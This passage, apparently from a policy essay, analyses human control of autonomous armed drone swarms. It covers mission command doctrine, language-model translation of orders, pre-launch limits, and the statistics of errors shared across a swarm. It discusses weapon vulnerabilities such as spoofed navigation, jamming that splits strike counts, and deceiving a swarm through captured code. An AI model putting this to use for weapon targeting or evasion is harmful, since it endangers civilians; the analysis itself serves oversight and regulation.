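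Suppose that a swarm has completed 500 realistic exercises, destroyed the armoured vehicles every time and harmed nothing else. The commander can say what the swarm does, but neither the commander nor its designers can explain how it does it. It is unclear whether the commander controls the swarm.

Roff and Moyes would have to find this control incomplete, because the user cannot question the system about its reasoning. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want weapons to explain why they propose a target. Horowitz and Scharre could be satisfied, since thorough tests and a trained operator meet their third component. The swarm appears to track the commander's reasons, and the commander may know enough about its effects to satisfy the tracing condition. People rely on abilities they cannot explain. Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, and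 a handler can know when a dolphin is reliable without understanding how its sonar works.

A definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, also leaves out explanation. A commander has "robust tracking control" over an outcome if there is an order that he or she can give such that:

1. if the commander gives it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations; and
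2. if the commander does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

The commander of the unexplained swarm seems to pass, because the vehicles are destroyed after the order and survive without it, at least in situations like the exercises. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander must also have good reason to believe that the real battlefield resembles the exercises, and that this reason is weaker in a crowded place where the enemy is trying to cause surprises.

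Understanding how a swarm works matters because successful exercises can't guarantee that it will work in battle. Even if the battlefield were exactly like the exercises, 500 faultless runs would be compatible with a failure in about one mission in 170. If the enemy hides its vehicles among buses, the exercises may reveal almost nothing about how the swarm will behave. A commander who knew that the swarm recognised vehicles by their heat could guess that warm buses would confuse it. A commander without that explanation would have to discover the problem from the results. Reliable behaviour may be enough for control when a mission is close to the tested conditions, but the further the mission departs from them, the more the commander needs to know about how the swarm works.

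### Pilots who never see the target

Merel Ekelhof, the lawyer who co-wrote the UNIDIR study, had earlier challenged an assumption behind the whole debate, that the people who operate today's weapons have the human control campaigners want to keep. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, she describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound at night, through thick cloud and heavy rain.

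Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of likely civilian harm and a recommended bomb. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the release area, where the aircraft's computer displays a suggested release time. The pilot presses the switch without seeing the compound, and satellite signals guide the bomb to it. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

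This comes uncomfortably close to pressing a button when a light comes on. Ekelhof argues that control is spread across the people who set the objectives, choose and check the targets, estimate the harm and pick the weapon, rather than resting with the pilot alone. She proposes asking how a military organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions. The Dutch government, which she has advised, likewise places much of the control at the planning stage.

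Her argument is a good corrective to judging a swarm only by what its operator does. The commander's choice of area, duration and confidence level may well matter more than anything the operator can do in 12 seconds. But control can be spread among many people only if someone makes each necessary decision. The F-16 example meets this condition because someone other than the pilot had studied the compound and decided that it was a lawful target. In the 2,000-drone case, the planners studied a brigade and an area, and if the drones attack without approval, nobody has judged the particular vehicle that a drone hits in the town.

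Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar criticism of the Dutch position. Control through planning can work for targets that people already know about and can locate, but not for targets that a weapon finds on the way. Ekelhof does discuss urgent missions, in which a pilot may receive too little information to know the type of target. Even then, somebody else has usually found the target and passed on its location.

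If pilots turn out to have little control, the proposed standard may be unrealistic, as Horowitz and Scharre say of ICRAC's, or some accepted practices may be worse than people assumed. Roff and Moyes leave open how far current practice should shape what we expect of future weapons. Ekelhof's description of the pilot cannot settle this, because it shows what armed forces do rather than what they ought to do.

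### Agreement without a definition

A different objection is that the phrase is too vague to be useful in law. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a master's project written at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Musco Eklund (2020) compared definitions from states and campaign groups. She found recurring elements, including an understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, predictability, the ability to intervene, and accountability. But the parties disagreed about what these meant in practice, including whether a weapon may select and attack targets by itself and whether an operator must always be able to cancel an attack. She concluded that the concept was not yet defined well enough to be the basis of any regulation, although its elements were a useful starting point for discussion.

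Defenders consider the vagueness an advantage. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), call it "constructive ambiguity". Governments that disagree on what makes a weapon autonomous can still agree that humans should control weapons, and negotiate from there. Roff and Moyes say the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the required control still has to be defined. The US government's preferred phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise. Existing law also relies on open terms, forbidding "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number.

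Ambiguity helps start a negotiation but becomes a problem if the negotiation ends without resolving it. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves describe the requirement for meaningful human control, if left unexplained, as little more than an empty box, and Horowitz and Scharre warn that it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Open terms such as "excessive" can be interpreted using decades of military practice and some court judgements, but nobody has comparable experience with large armed swarms.

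Suppose two states sign a treaty that requires meaningful human control, without further detail. Each then carries out the 2,000-drone mission. One has 15 people judge every target in the town. The other has its commander study the area for a day, launch the drones and let them attack without further approval. Both could claim to comply, the second by pointing to its careful planning. If the treaty answered Musco Eklund's two questions, even if only for populated areas, the second state would know whether it could launch.

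## Delegating intent: can a swarm be commanded as soldiers are?

Modern armies have a doctrine, called mission command, for directing soldiers the commander cannot see. The commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. If a commander could direct a swarm this way, human control would not depend on anyone watching the drones.

Some buyers of swarm software describe it in these terms. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants software that lets people "work the way they already command", according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Whether this is possible depends on how much mission command relies on the orders and how much it relies on the people who receive them.

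### From Auftragstaktik to mission command

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's main manual on the subject, traces the doctrine to the German concept of *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"). After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena, the reformers who rebuilt it realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan was certain to hold beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to subordinates. He warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and ends up with more than he can do. The German army wrote his ideas into its regulations in 1888.

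American doctrine likewise starts from the observation that no one person in combat knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with the number of them. The commander therefore states an intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and of how things should stand when it ends. It should be easy for soldiers two levels down to remember. Mission orders accompany the intent and specify the results subordinates must achieve, but not how to achieve them.

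Subordinates must then exercise "disciplined initiative". They follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation. Then they act on their own to achieve the intent, and report when they can. The Army treats this as a duty as well as a permission. Disciplined initiative depends on mutual trust, which people build over time through shared experience, and on a shared understanding of the situation and the purpose.

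An exchange of letters from the American Civil War shows how this can work. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up a Confederate army and get as far as he could into enemy country. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it. Sherman sent his plan within a week, and added that he would keep the Confederate commander too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant could tell from the reply that Sherman had understood the purpose as well as the task.

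British and NATO doctrine is similar. The principles in the Centre for Army Leadership's *Mission Command and Leadership on Operations Since 1991* include trust, mutual understanding, freedom of action and a responsibility to act on the superior commander's intent. NATO made mission command its overarching philosophy of command in 2022, according to *Multinational Mission Command* (2025).

The US Army also distinguishes command from control, but not in the same way as the UNIDIR study. Command is a person's lawful authority over subordinates, and it includes leading them and answering for what they do. Control means regulating forces, mainly through directions, information and feedback, so that they carry out the commander's intent. Software can help a great deal with control. Command is harder to extend to a drone, because a machine has no duty to obey and nobody can lead or motivate it.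 The rule that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility still applies to swarms.

### The argument from generals to swarms

The case for commanding a swarm like an army has four steps:

1. A general controls thousands of soldiers without watching each of them.
2. The general does this through intent, orders and limits.
3. A commander can give a swarm intent, orders and limits too.
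4. One person can therefore control a swarm of thousands.

This is a strong argument against the view that control requires constant watching. Mission command also seems well suited to a swarm whose radio link may fail. As early as 1905, US Army officers were under regulations to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change in the meantime. The current manual describes mission command as the doctrinal solution to poor communications.

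Generals control their armies less completely than the argument suggests. In May 1940, German units heading for France through the Ardennes forest ignored their assigned routes and put the whole advance at risk. General von Kleist blamed independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty. In peacetime, armies often give junior leaders too little independence. Before the 2019 manual appeared, General Townsend said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. Mandatory training had left junior leaders with too few chances to lead.

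Still, generals control armies well enough to win wars and answer for them. The second step is weaker because it leaves out much of what makes intent, orders and limits work.

### The officers in between

A general's order reaches soldiers through brigade, battalion, company, platoon and squad leaders, each of whom directs only a few subordinates. The U.S. Army calls the number under one commander the span of control. An Army manual quotes the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who thought the average brain could handle "three to six other brains". The Army sets no fixed number, but says a commander can closely supervise fewer subordinates when the situation is changing fast. Commanders with too many subordinates can no longer consider each one and begin to think of them as "a single, inflexible mass". The only remedy the manual offers is to group them into fewer parts, which adds a level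 of command.

If each leader of a force of 2,000 soldiers had about five subordinates, the force would need 400 leaders at the lowest level, 80 above them, then 16, then 4, and finally one commander. That makes 501 leaders, or about one person in five. The commander doesn't need to watch each soldier because the lowest-level leaders do.

Software can do part of these leaders' work. At Fort Campbell, the OFFSET team's dispatcher picked vehicles for each task and sent them instructions, much as a junior officer might. But a lieutenant also looks at the ground, notices what the order left out, and tells the captain when the plan isn't working. This is why the Army describes control as a two-way flow of information. A swarm's software reports what its designers programmed it to report, so if they didn't think to include funeral processions, the operator may never learn of one.

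### What soldiers bring to an order

On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked anything nearby that looked like German or Italian forces, rather than spending hours trying to regroup. Some German reports put their strength at ten times the true figure. The US Army presents their actions as a model of initiative.

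A swarm that lost contact and attacked everything that looked military would alarm most people. We judge the paratroopers differently because we assume they could tell a farm cart from a gun carriage and would stop shooting at men who surrendered. They learned this from their training and from living among other people, so nobody had to put it in their orders.

The Army's preference for action depends on the same background. A 1941 manual warned soldiers that inaction would bring "more severe censure" than an error of judgement. Current doctrine tells subordinates to act, within the commander's intent, when they are unsure whether to consult their commander or seize a fleeting opportunity. This is reasonable advice for people who know what counts as an opportunity, but an armed drone programmed to follow it could fire at an object it had not reliably identified. In a town, designers would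 want the opposite rule, under which the drone holds its fire in uncertain cases, but that would remove much of the initiative that mission command requires.

Soldiers can also ask what an order means. The Army wants commanders to deliver their intent in person when possible, so that subordinates can clear up specific points immediately. A drone with a working radio could send questions too, but 2,000 drones could send more questions than a single operator could answer.

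*AJP-01*, NATO's main doctrine, associates high levels of trust with units that have trained or operated together. A commander can't share hardship with a drone but can test it thousands of times, which may give better grounds for trust than a few weeks with new troops. The Army accepts that commanders sometimes have to assume a basic level of competence in units they have just received. Testing can therefore justify relying on a swarm, at least in conditions like those of the tests, but it cannot give the swarm the background knowledge that lets a soldier fill the gaps in an order.

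### Refusing an order

International law requires every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any reasonable person would recognise as criminal. A general who wants to massacre villagers needs many soldiers to agree, but with a swarm might need only one operator.

Soldiers' refusal to obey unlawful orders is an unreliable safeguard, though it saved lives at My Lai in Vietnam. American troops killed hundreds of unarmed villagers there on 16 March 1968. A few soldiers would not take part, and Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had some of them flown to safety. But many other soldiers obeyed or did nothing.

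Designers could program a swarm to reject certain orders, such as an attack on a listed hospital. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any use of force that broke rules programmed in advance. Such software might refuse more consistently than frightened young soldiers do. However, it could recognise only the violations its rules describe, and whoever controls the software could change the rules. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued that a dictator could use robots against his own people without fearing that they would turn on him, as troops might.

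Arkin makes a stronger point about crimes that nobody orders. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that robots could behave more humanely than soldiers because they feel no anger or fear and, with no need to protect themselves, can hold fire when they are uncertain. In November 2005, US marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians in Haditha after a roadside bomb killed one of their comrades, a loss that would not have made a drone want revenge.

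Comparisons between swarms and soldiers should count this as a real advantage, but it prevents only one kind of failure. A machine without anger is less likely to go beyond a lawful order, but that doesn't make it any more likely to refuse an unlawful one. It can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with emotion, as the software that proposed attacking white pickups did.

### Plain language for machines

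The Pentagon is trying to build software that turns a commander's intent, expressed through speech, text or touch, into "machine execution" by a mixed fleet. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, Donovan's group and the US Navy launched a competition for this software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, with up to $100 million in prizes. Donovan wants people to state the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities, instead of clicking through menus. He also says the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

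The competition runs in stages, or "sprints", and a company that fails one cannot enter the next. In January, Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reported that the stages would run over six months. They had evidently not finished by 19 November, when the Pentagon announced that the programme had "advanced" and promised to publish results when it was complete. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the announcement, names no winners and gives no fleet sizes or error rates.

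The guidance for companies contains sample orders in plain language. One is for five craft to take up a formation, and another is for vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Both state tasks and conditions rather than a purpose, and the second leaves the software to decide what counts as a threat. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* contains a similar fictional exchange, in which an officer sends three underwater drones an order with a personal authorisation code, and one of them destroys a target. The officer approves a particular attack rather than delegating the decision.

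Breaking Defense reports that the Orchestrator should be able to adapt its plan to new information without pausing for human instructions. According to the guidance, the radio link will fail at times, and the display must show communications and autonomous behaviour realistically, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is sensible because an operator who has just given an order in ordinary English may well assume that the drones received it and that the software understood it as a person would.

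Even in a small demonstration, it can be unclear which tasks people do and which the software does. A Pentagon video of an experiment on 8 January shows one drone leading three others against three simulated tanks. The narrator says the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets.

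Research on translating orders shows some of what can go wrong. *CommandSwarm* (2026) describes a system for simulated swarms that turns spoken or written orders into behaviour trees, which are branching instructions for what each robot should try and what it should do next. A checker rejects text in the wrong format, malformed text, incomplete trees, and trees containing actions the robots don't support. *CommandSwarm* warns that a tree can look plausible and still fail to run.

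A valid tree that does something the operator didn't mean is more dangerous than one that fails to run, because a failure to run is easy to notice. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (2025) reports success and accuracy separately for robot programs written by a language model. When a small model used standard error messages to correct its work, it succeeded in 22 of 25 cases but was accurate in only 16. Clearer error messages improved both results. A checker can confirm that a program follows the rules of its language, but it can't determine from those rules alone what the operator wanted.

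*Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) tested a different system on various robots in 20 scenarios. People judged how well it had interpreted each command, and its average accuracy was 93 per cent. If it read each line of a six-line order with that accuracy, and errors were independent, there would be a 35 per cent chance of at least one mistake. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than the small model in the earlier experiment, so neither result predicts how often a modern Orchestrator would fail. But even a rare mistake matters more in a swarm than in an army, because a misread order could reach every drone at once.

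The software could restate the order and show its plan before launch, as Sherman did for Grant. Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator already checks mission plans before it assigns roles to the vehicles, according to NextGen Defense. These steps help only if someone compares the plan with what the commander meant, because a plan based on a misinterpreted order may still pass the software's own checks.

Speech also takes time to process. The faster of the two speech systems that *CommandSwarm* compared took about four seconds per command. That is acceptable for ordering a search, but too slow for stopping a strike, so an order to hold fire should have its own button.

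Armed forces are still working out what to tell their own people about drones. Richard Creed, who directs the office that writes US Army doctrine, says most of the past year's efforts went into fielding systems and learning to use them. As units gain expertise, "we can better determine what the doctrine should say", he says in the Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'*.

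### A mission order for 2,000 drones

Suppose the commander in the 2,000-drone case writes a six-line mission order to protect friendly troops holding a bridge. The table shows how engineers might translate the order into settings for the drones.

| Line of the order | Machine constraint | What the constraint leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the brigade from attacking our troops at the bridge tomorrow. | None, or stop after a set number of hits | Whether the drones have already achieved the purpose, or it no longer matters |
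| Destroy the brigade's armoured vehicles. | Attack anything the software classifies as an armoured vehicle with at least 90 per cent confidence | Whether it belongs to the brigade, and whether it is an ambulance or a wreck |
| Stay inside the 20 km by 20 km area and finish within the hour. | Map coordinates and a timer | Very little |
| Spare the people of the town. | Inside the town, hold fire if the software detects a civilian within 50 metres | People indoors or out of view, and any weighing of harm against military advantage |
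| Hit vehicles heading for the bridge first. | Rank targets by direction of travel | Vehicles on a winding road or a detour |
| If you lose contact, use your initiative. | Continue with the same settings for ten minutes, then hold fire | The initiative |

The area and the time limit carry over almost unchanged, but the purpose is almost entirely lost. A human subordinate would use that purpose to interpret the other five lines. Suppose half an hour into the mission, crews start climbing out of their vehicles with their hands up. A lieutenant would see that the brigade was surrendering, stop the attack and report it. The drones would keep hitting vehicles and could kill the crews standing next to them. The 50-metre rule would not protect these soldiers, because it applies only to civilians.

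Corporal Alvin York, another of the U.S. Army's examples of mission command, was in a comparable position in October 1918. His group had orders to get behind the German machine guns that were holding up an American attack. Although the order was about machine guns, York understood its purpose and accepted when a captured German officer offered to make his men surrender. He eventually brought back 132 prisoners.

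Engineers could add rules about surrender and ambulances, but each rule would cover only a case that somebody had foreseen. Commanders state their intent mainly to help subordinates handle unforeseen cases.

A language model might recover some of what the settings lose. Engineers could give it the first line as written, along with reports and images from the drones, and have it warn the operator if the brigade seemed to be surrendering. James Johnson, a scholar of international security, argues in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022) that AI cannot reliably replace human judgement about what a situation means. He wrote before the current generation of language models, which can reason about a purpose stated in plain English, so his conclusion needs testing again. The translation experiments tested an easier skill, turning a task into steps. A better test would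 give the model an order that no longer served its purpose and record whether it flagged the problem.

### More officers, or tighter orders

Supporters of swarm command could accept these objections and restore some human layers. If 25 operators each ran 80 drones over a 4 km by 4 km square, each would handle an average of 12 strikes in the hour, with five minutes for each. Five leaders could supervise the operators and report to the commander, making 31 people in all. Each operator could study the streets in their part of the town beforehand, and any of the 31 could question or refuse an order.

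Strikes would not be evenly spread over the squares, so an operator who found a column of vehicles would still face a rush of strikes while others had nothing to do. The Army also warns that extra layers slow the movement of information. The arrangement would also take 31 people, while the Pentagon wants a single operator.

Another reply is that mission command allows tight control. The U.S. Army tells commanders to decide how much freedom to give subordinates based on the situation, including trust, training, shared understanding, and legal and ethical ambiguity. Some operations, such as air assaults and river crossings, need close coordination and may call for centralised control. A commander could therefore give a swarm detailed orders and very little initiative.

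Detailed orders are probably the right way to command today's swarms, but they make the comparison with generals much weaker. They work only as far as the commander can foresee what will happen. The French army of 1940 relied on carefully planned, centralised operations, which depended on good communications, a clear picture of the battle and an equally deliberate enemy. German forces moved too fast for this approach. In the 2,000-drone case, the commander may be able to write detailed orders for the open country, but not for the changing traffic of the town.

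## Limits set before launch, and errors repeated across the swarm

Detailed orders for a swarm are mostly limits. The drones may attack only certain objects, in a certain area, until a certain time. If people choose these limits well, it may seem that nobody has to judge each strike, because the drones are unable or forbidden to make strikes that people would object to.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross examined how far this can work in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020). The study starts from the problem that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. It groups the remedies into three kinds: limits on the weapon itself, control over its surroundings, and human supervision while it operates. Experts at the study's 2019 workshop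 disagreed about whether better technology could one day overcome the problem, but both sides accepted all three kinds as a minimum.

One operator can provide little of the supervision that a large swarm requires. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke of one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Under this formula, 2,000 drones with one warhead each would require 4,001 people.

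The surroundings are also hard to control on land. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships to stay out. Armies have fenced and signposted minefields, but according to Boulanin and colleagues this did not reduce the danger to civilians. In the 2,000-drone case, the commander could warn the town to stay off the roads for an hour, but the brigade would hear the warning too. The commander therefore has to rely mostly on the limits set on the drones.

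### Why a ship's gun is easier to limit

Such limits have worked for older weapons such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx, automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why these guns have raised far fewer concerns than newer weapons. The guns do not roam, so the crew knows roughly where they will fire. The crew is beside them and can switch them off if something changes. Their targets are also simple, since few other objects in the sky resemble an incoming missile.

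The swarm in the 2,000-drone case has none of these advantages. It roams over 400 square kilometres, looking for vehicles on roads that civilians also use, and its operator may be far away. PAX campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but its comparison is useful to either side because it suggests which limits would make a swarm more like a ship's gun.

### How each limit works and how it fails

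Some limits are physical. A drone whose battery lasts 70 minutes cannot attack anything after two hours, whatever its software does. Other limits are rules in the software, which work only if the drone correctly measures what the rule refers to.

Engineers limit the type of target by giving the software a target profile, a pattern of shape, heat, movement or radio signals that an object must match. Boulanin and colleagues consider this safest for things that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles. A profile broad enough to cover army trucks will also cover civilian trucks. Even a narrow profile describes a pattern rather than the object. Kayser and Pletsch mention software that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, and a test in which marines escaped detection by hiding in boxes or turning somersaults. A profile may also fit an object that is no longer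 a threat, such as a wrecked tank that civilians are searching for scrap metal.

A drone restricted to certain targets can still hit something else. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators believe that its software chose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, reports that the drone's developers had trained it to identify propane tanks. It missed the tanks, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. Boulanin and colleagues also list a weapon's effects as something to limit. A smaller warhead does less harm when a drone misses, whether or not the software recognised the target correctly.

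To keep drones inside an area, software compares their position with a map. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) described a trial on Salisbury Plain in which drones flew to a location and swarming software divided up the sector. The map can also mark places the drones must not attack, such as hospitals. But an enemy can shift where the software applies these boundaries by feeding the drones false navigation signals. If every drone calculates its position as 500 metres east of where it really is, the software will misplace every protected zone by 500 metres. Limited battery life does little to confine the drones, because a drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour for an hour can go well beyond a 20-kilometre square.

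In a Swedish trial, humans limited the area and the drone chose the target. In January 2026, at a snow-covered test range in Karlskoga, a small drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Amir (2026) reported in September, in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, that the drone relied on a map humans had drawn. According to InternetUA, people also set the other parameters and pressed the start button, and a standby pilot never had to take over. The trial is good evidence that a drone can find and rank targets within human limits, but because it involved one drone on a test range, it is weak evidence that such limits would protect a town.

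Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the developer's software in what may be a related test at Karlskoga, and shows how a mistake about a target's type can also cause a mistake about whether it is within the permitted area. The drone uses an object's size in the picture and the known size of that type of vehicle to calculate how far away it is. If the software mistakes a 4-metre car for an 8-metre missile launcher, it will place the car twice as far away as it is, perhaps on the wrong side of a boundary. A safer design would also check the drone's own position immediately before it attacks.

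Time is the easiest limit to enforce, because either a timer or an empty battery can end the mission. The designer still has to decide what a drone does if its warhead is unused when time runs out. It could return, land in a chosen place or destroy itself, though self-destruction is dangerous over a street.

A limit on the number of strikes needs a count that covers the whole swarm. If the limit is 300 and the drones share a running total by radio, jamming could split them into two groups that each count to 300, for 600 strikes in all. The commander could instead give 300 of the drones permission for one strike each before launch. That limit would hold under jamming, but many permissions would go unused because the enemy had shot down the drones holding them or those drones were nowhere near a target.

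Abort conditions can fail together with the target profile when both rely on the same recognition software. A rule to hold fire near civilians is of little use if the software meant to detect them has mistaken their bus for an armoured vehicle. It is better to add triggers that don't depend on recognising objects. The swarm could stop if it made more than 200 strikes in ten minutes, if most of its strikes fell on one street, or if its navigation instruments gave conflicting readings.

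Losing the radio link weakens several of these limits at once. The drones may no longer share a count, and a new protected zone may reach only some of them. In Scaleout's system, drones that lose contact store what they have seen and exchange it later, so for a while they may act on different information about the battlefield. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the other restrictions, such as those on targets, matter more where an enemy may jam the link. The drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no radio link, since Staples reports that investigators found no antenna in the wreckage.

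### Six errors or three hundred

Suppose the limits work as intended but 2 per cent of the 300 strikes in the 2,000-drone case are still wrong, an average of 6 per mission. The danger also depends on whether the errors are independent.

If they are, the number will stay close to 6. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

√(300 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 2.4

About 94 per cent of missions would have between 2 and 10 errors, and fewer than one in 2,000 would have more than 15. A commander could plan for errors in this range, even though they are unwelcome.

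Now suppose that the drones make no random errors, but on each mission there is a 2 per cent chance that a fault in their shared software will make them misread every target. The average is still 6 errors per mission, but 49 missions out of 50 have none and the other has 300, so the standard deviation rises to 42. A commander who had run 20 perfect missions might reasonably think the swarm was safe, although a swarm with this fault has a 67 per cent chance of completing 20 missions without an error.

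Real errors will mostly fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe how far errors go together with a correlation, ρ, which here runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (all or none). For *n* strikes with an error rate *p*, the standard deviation is

√(*np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors raises the standard deviation of the number of mistaken strikes from 2.4 to 9.7. Chance errors across the 300 strikes then average out only as well as they would across about 19 independent strikes.

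Drones in a swarm are likely to make the same errors because they usually run the same software, operate in the same weather and face the same camouflage. Scaleout warns that unfamiliar conditions, camouflage or new types of target will make its detection software less accurate. Its remedy is to combine what different units learn into a common model and send updates to "entire swarms of drones". This method would spread a bad update as quickly as an improvement.

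An enemy may also look for faults that the drones share. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators could read the object-recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage because it was unencrypted. If a swarm used identical software, an enemy could learn from one captured drone how to deceive the rest, perhaps by making military vehicles look civilian or by drawing attacks onto civilian ones.

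For the same reason, agreement among drones can be misleading. If five drones inspect a vehicle and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of misreading it, all five will be wrong about once in 300 million cases. If they share a fault that makes them misread it 2 per cent of the time, all five will be wrong that often. Viewing the vehicle from different angles helps somewhat, and different sensors or separately developed software would probably help more. But software from two companies may still make similar mistakes if it was trained on similar pictures.

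### Caps and staged releases

A cap on strikes reduces harm whether the drones' errors are independent or shared, but it helps more when they are shared. A cap of 100 cuts independent errors from about 6 to 2, roughly in proportion to the useful strikes the commander gives up. If the drones share a fault, the cap cuts the number of wrong strikes in the worst mission from 300 to 100.

The cap matters even more if the fault makes the drones misclassify civilian cars as armoured vehicles, because they would then find far more than 300 "targets". If each drone can strike once, the swarm could make up to 2,000 strikes. A cap slightly above the planned 300 would prevent most of them and barely restrict a normal mission.

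In a staged release, the swarm makes a few strikes and then waits for people to check the results before continuing. The table is based on the assumptions that the swarm pauses after the first 20 strikes and that reviewers recognise a shared fault when they see one.

| Limit | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 300 strikes, no pause | About 6 per mission | 300 in one mission out of 50 |
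| Cap of 100 strikes | About 2 per mission | 100 in one mission out of 50 |
| Pause after 20 strikes, then up to 300 | About 6 per mission | 20 in one mission out of 50 |

The pause does little about independent errors, because the first 20 strikes have a 67 per cent chance of containing none. But it cuts the average number of wrong strikes caused by a shared fault from 6 per mission to 0.4, and keeps most of the military value of the other 280 strikes.

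Reviewers would need a rule for when to stop the mission. If errors were independent, one mistake in the first 20 strikes would be common, but three or more would occur in fewer than one mission in a hundred. Three mistakes would therefore be a strong sign of a fault across the whole swarm, although a commander might reasonably stop after one.

Reviewing the first 20 strikes at two minutes each would take one person 40 minutes of the hour, but ten people only four. The review catches only faults that have already appeared. If the first 20 strikes all take place in open country, it may not show that the software mistakes buses for armoured vehicles. The commander should therefore stage the release by place as well as by number, with a separate pause after the first few strikes in the town.

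### What a test of one drone misses

The errors described so far can occur without the drones influencing one another, but drones in a swarm also react to their neighbours. Kayser and Pletsch warn of "error cascades", in which one drone's malfunction affects other drones or the whole swarm. In Scaleout's system, for example, drones share records of what they have detected. If a similar system treated each report as evidence, one false report could attract several drones, whose own doubtful sightings could then seem to confirm it.

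A swarm can behave in unintended ways even if every drone follows its rules. Suppose each drone must stay inside a boundary on the map and at least 50 metres from its neighbours, and the designers gave spacing priority to avoid collisions. A drone tested alone never crosses the boundary. But when hundreds gather near the edge, those at the front may cross it to keep their distance from those behind.

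Damage from one drone's attack can also affect what other drones target. If the software looks for warm engines, it may identify a burning vehicle as a strong match. A second and third drone could then attack the wreck while people are trying to rescue the wounded. A test that ended with the first hit would not reveal this.

Tests of single drones can still show how often the software misidentifies objects in given conditions, and whether the clock, the map and the rules for a lost link work. Tests of how drones interact require many drones and are rarer. The live-fire test in Florida in January used three drones against three targets, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Auterion told Biggs it had flown 22 drones, which form 231 possible pairs, while 2,000 drones form 1,999,000. Most pairs would never come near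 each other, but the larger swarm could produce far more combinations that nobody has tried.

Developers fill much of this gap with simulation. A representative of Applied Intuition UK, the company behind the British swarm test in April, described it to Janes as a "key accelerator". A simulator can fly 2,000 drones thousands of times, jam their radios and crowd them against a boundary, so it is well suited to finding faults in the rules for how drones interact. It is less reliable for finding faults in recognition, because a simulated town contains only the objects and weather its designers thought to include.

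Shared faults also limit what testers can learn from a trial. A trial with 300 strikes on one dry afternoon provides a lot of evidence about independent errors, but it counts as only one observation for a fault that affects the whole swarm. To be 95 per cent confident that such a fault occurs in fewer than one mission in 50, testers would need 149 faultless missions in a row, in conditions that represent real use. After every software update, the earlier tests may no longer count. Boulanin and colleagues say that complete predictability is impossible because engineers cannot foresee how a system will behave in every situation.

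### When the map goes out of date

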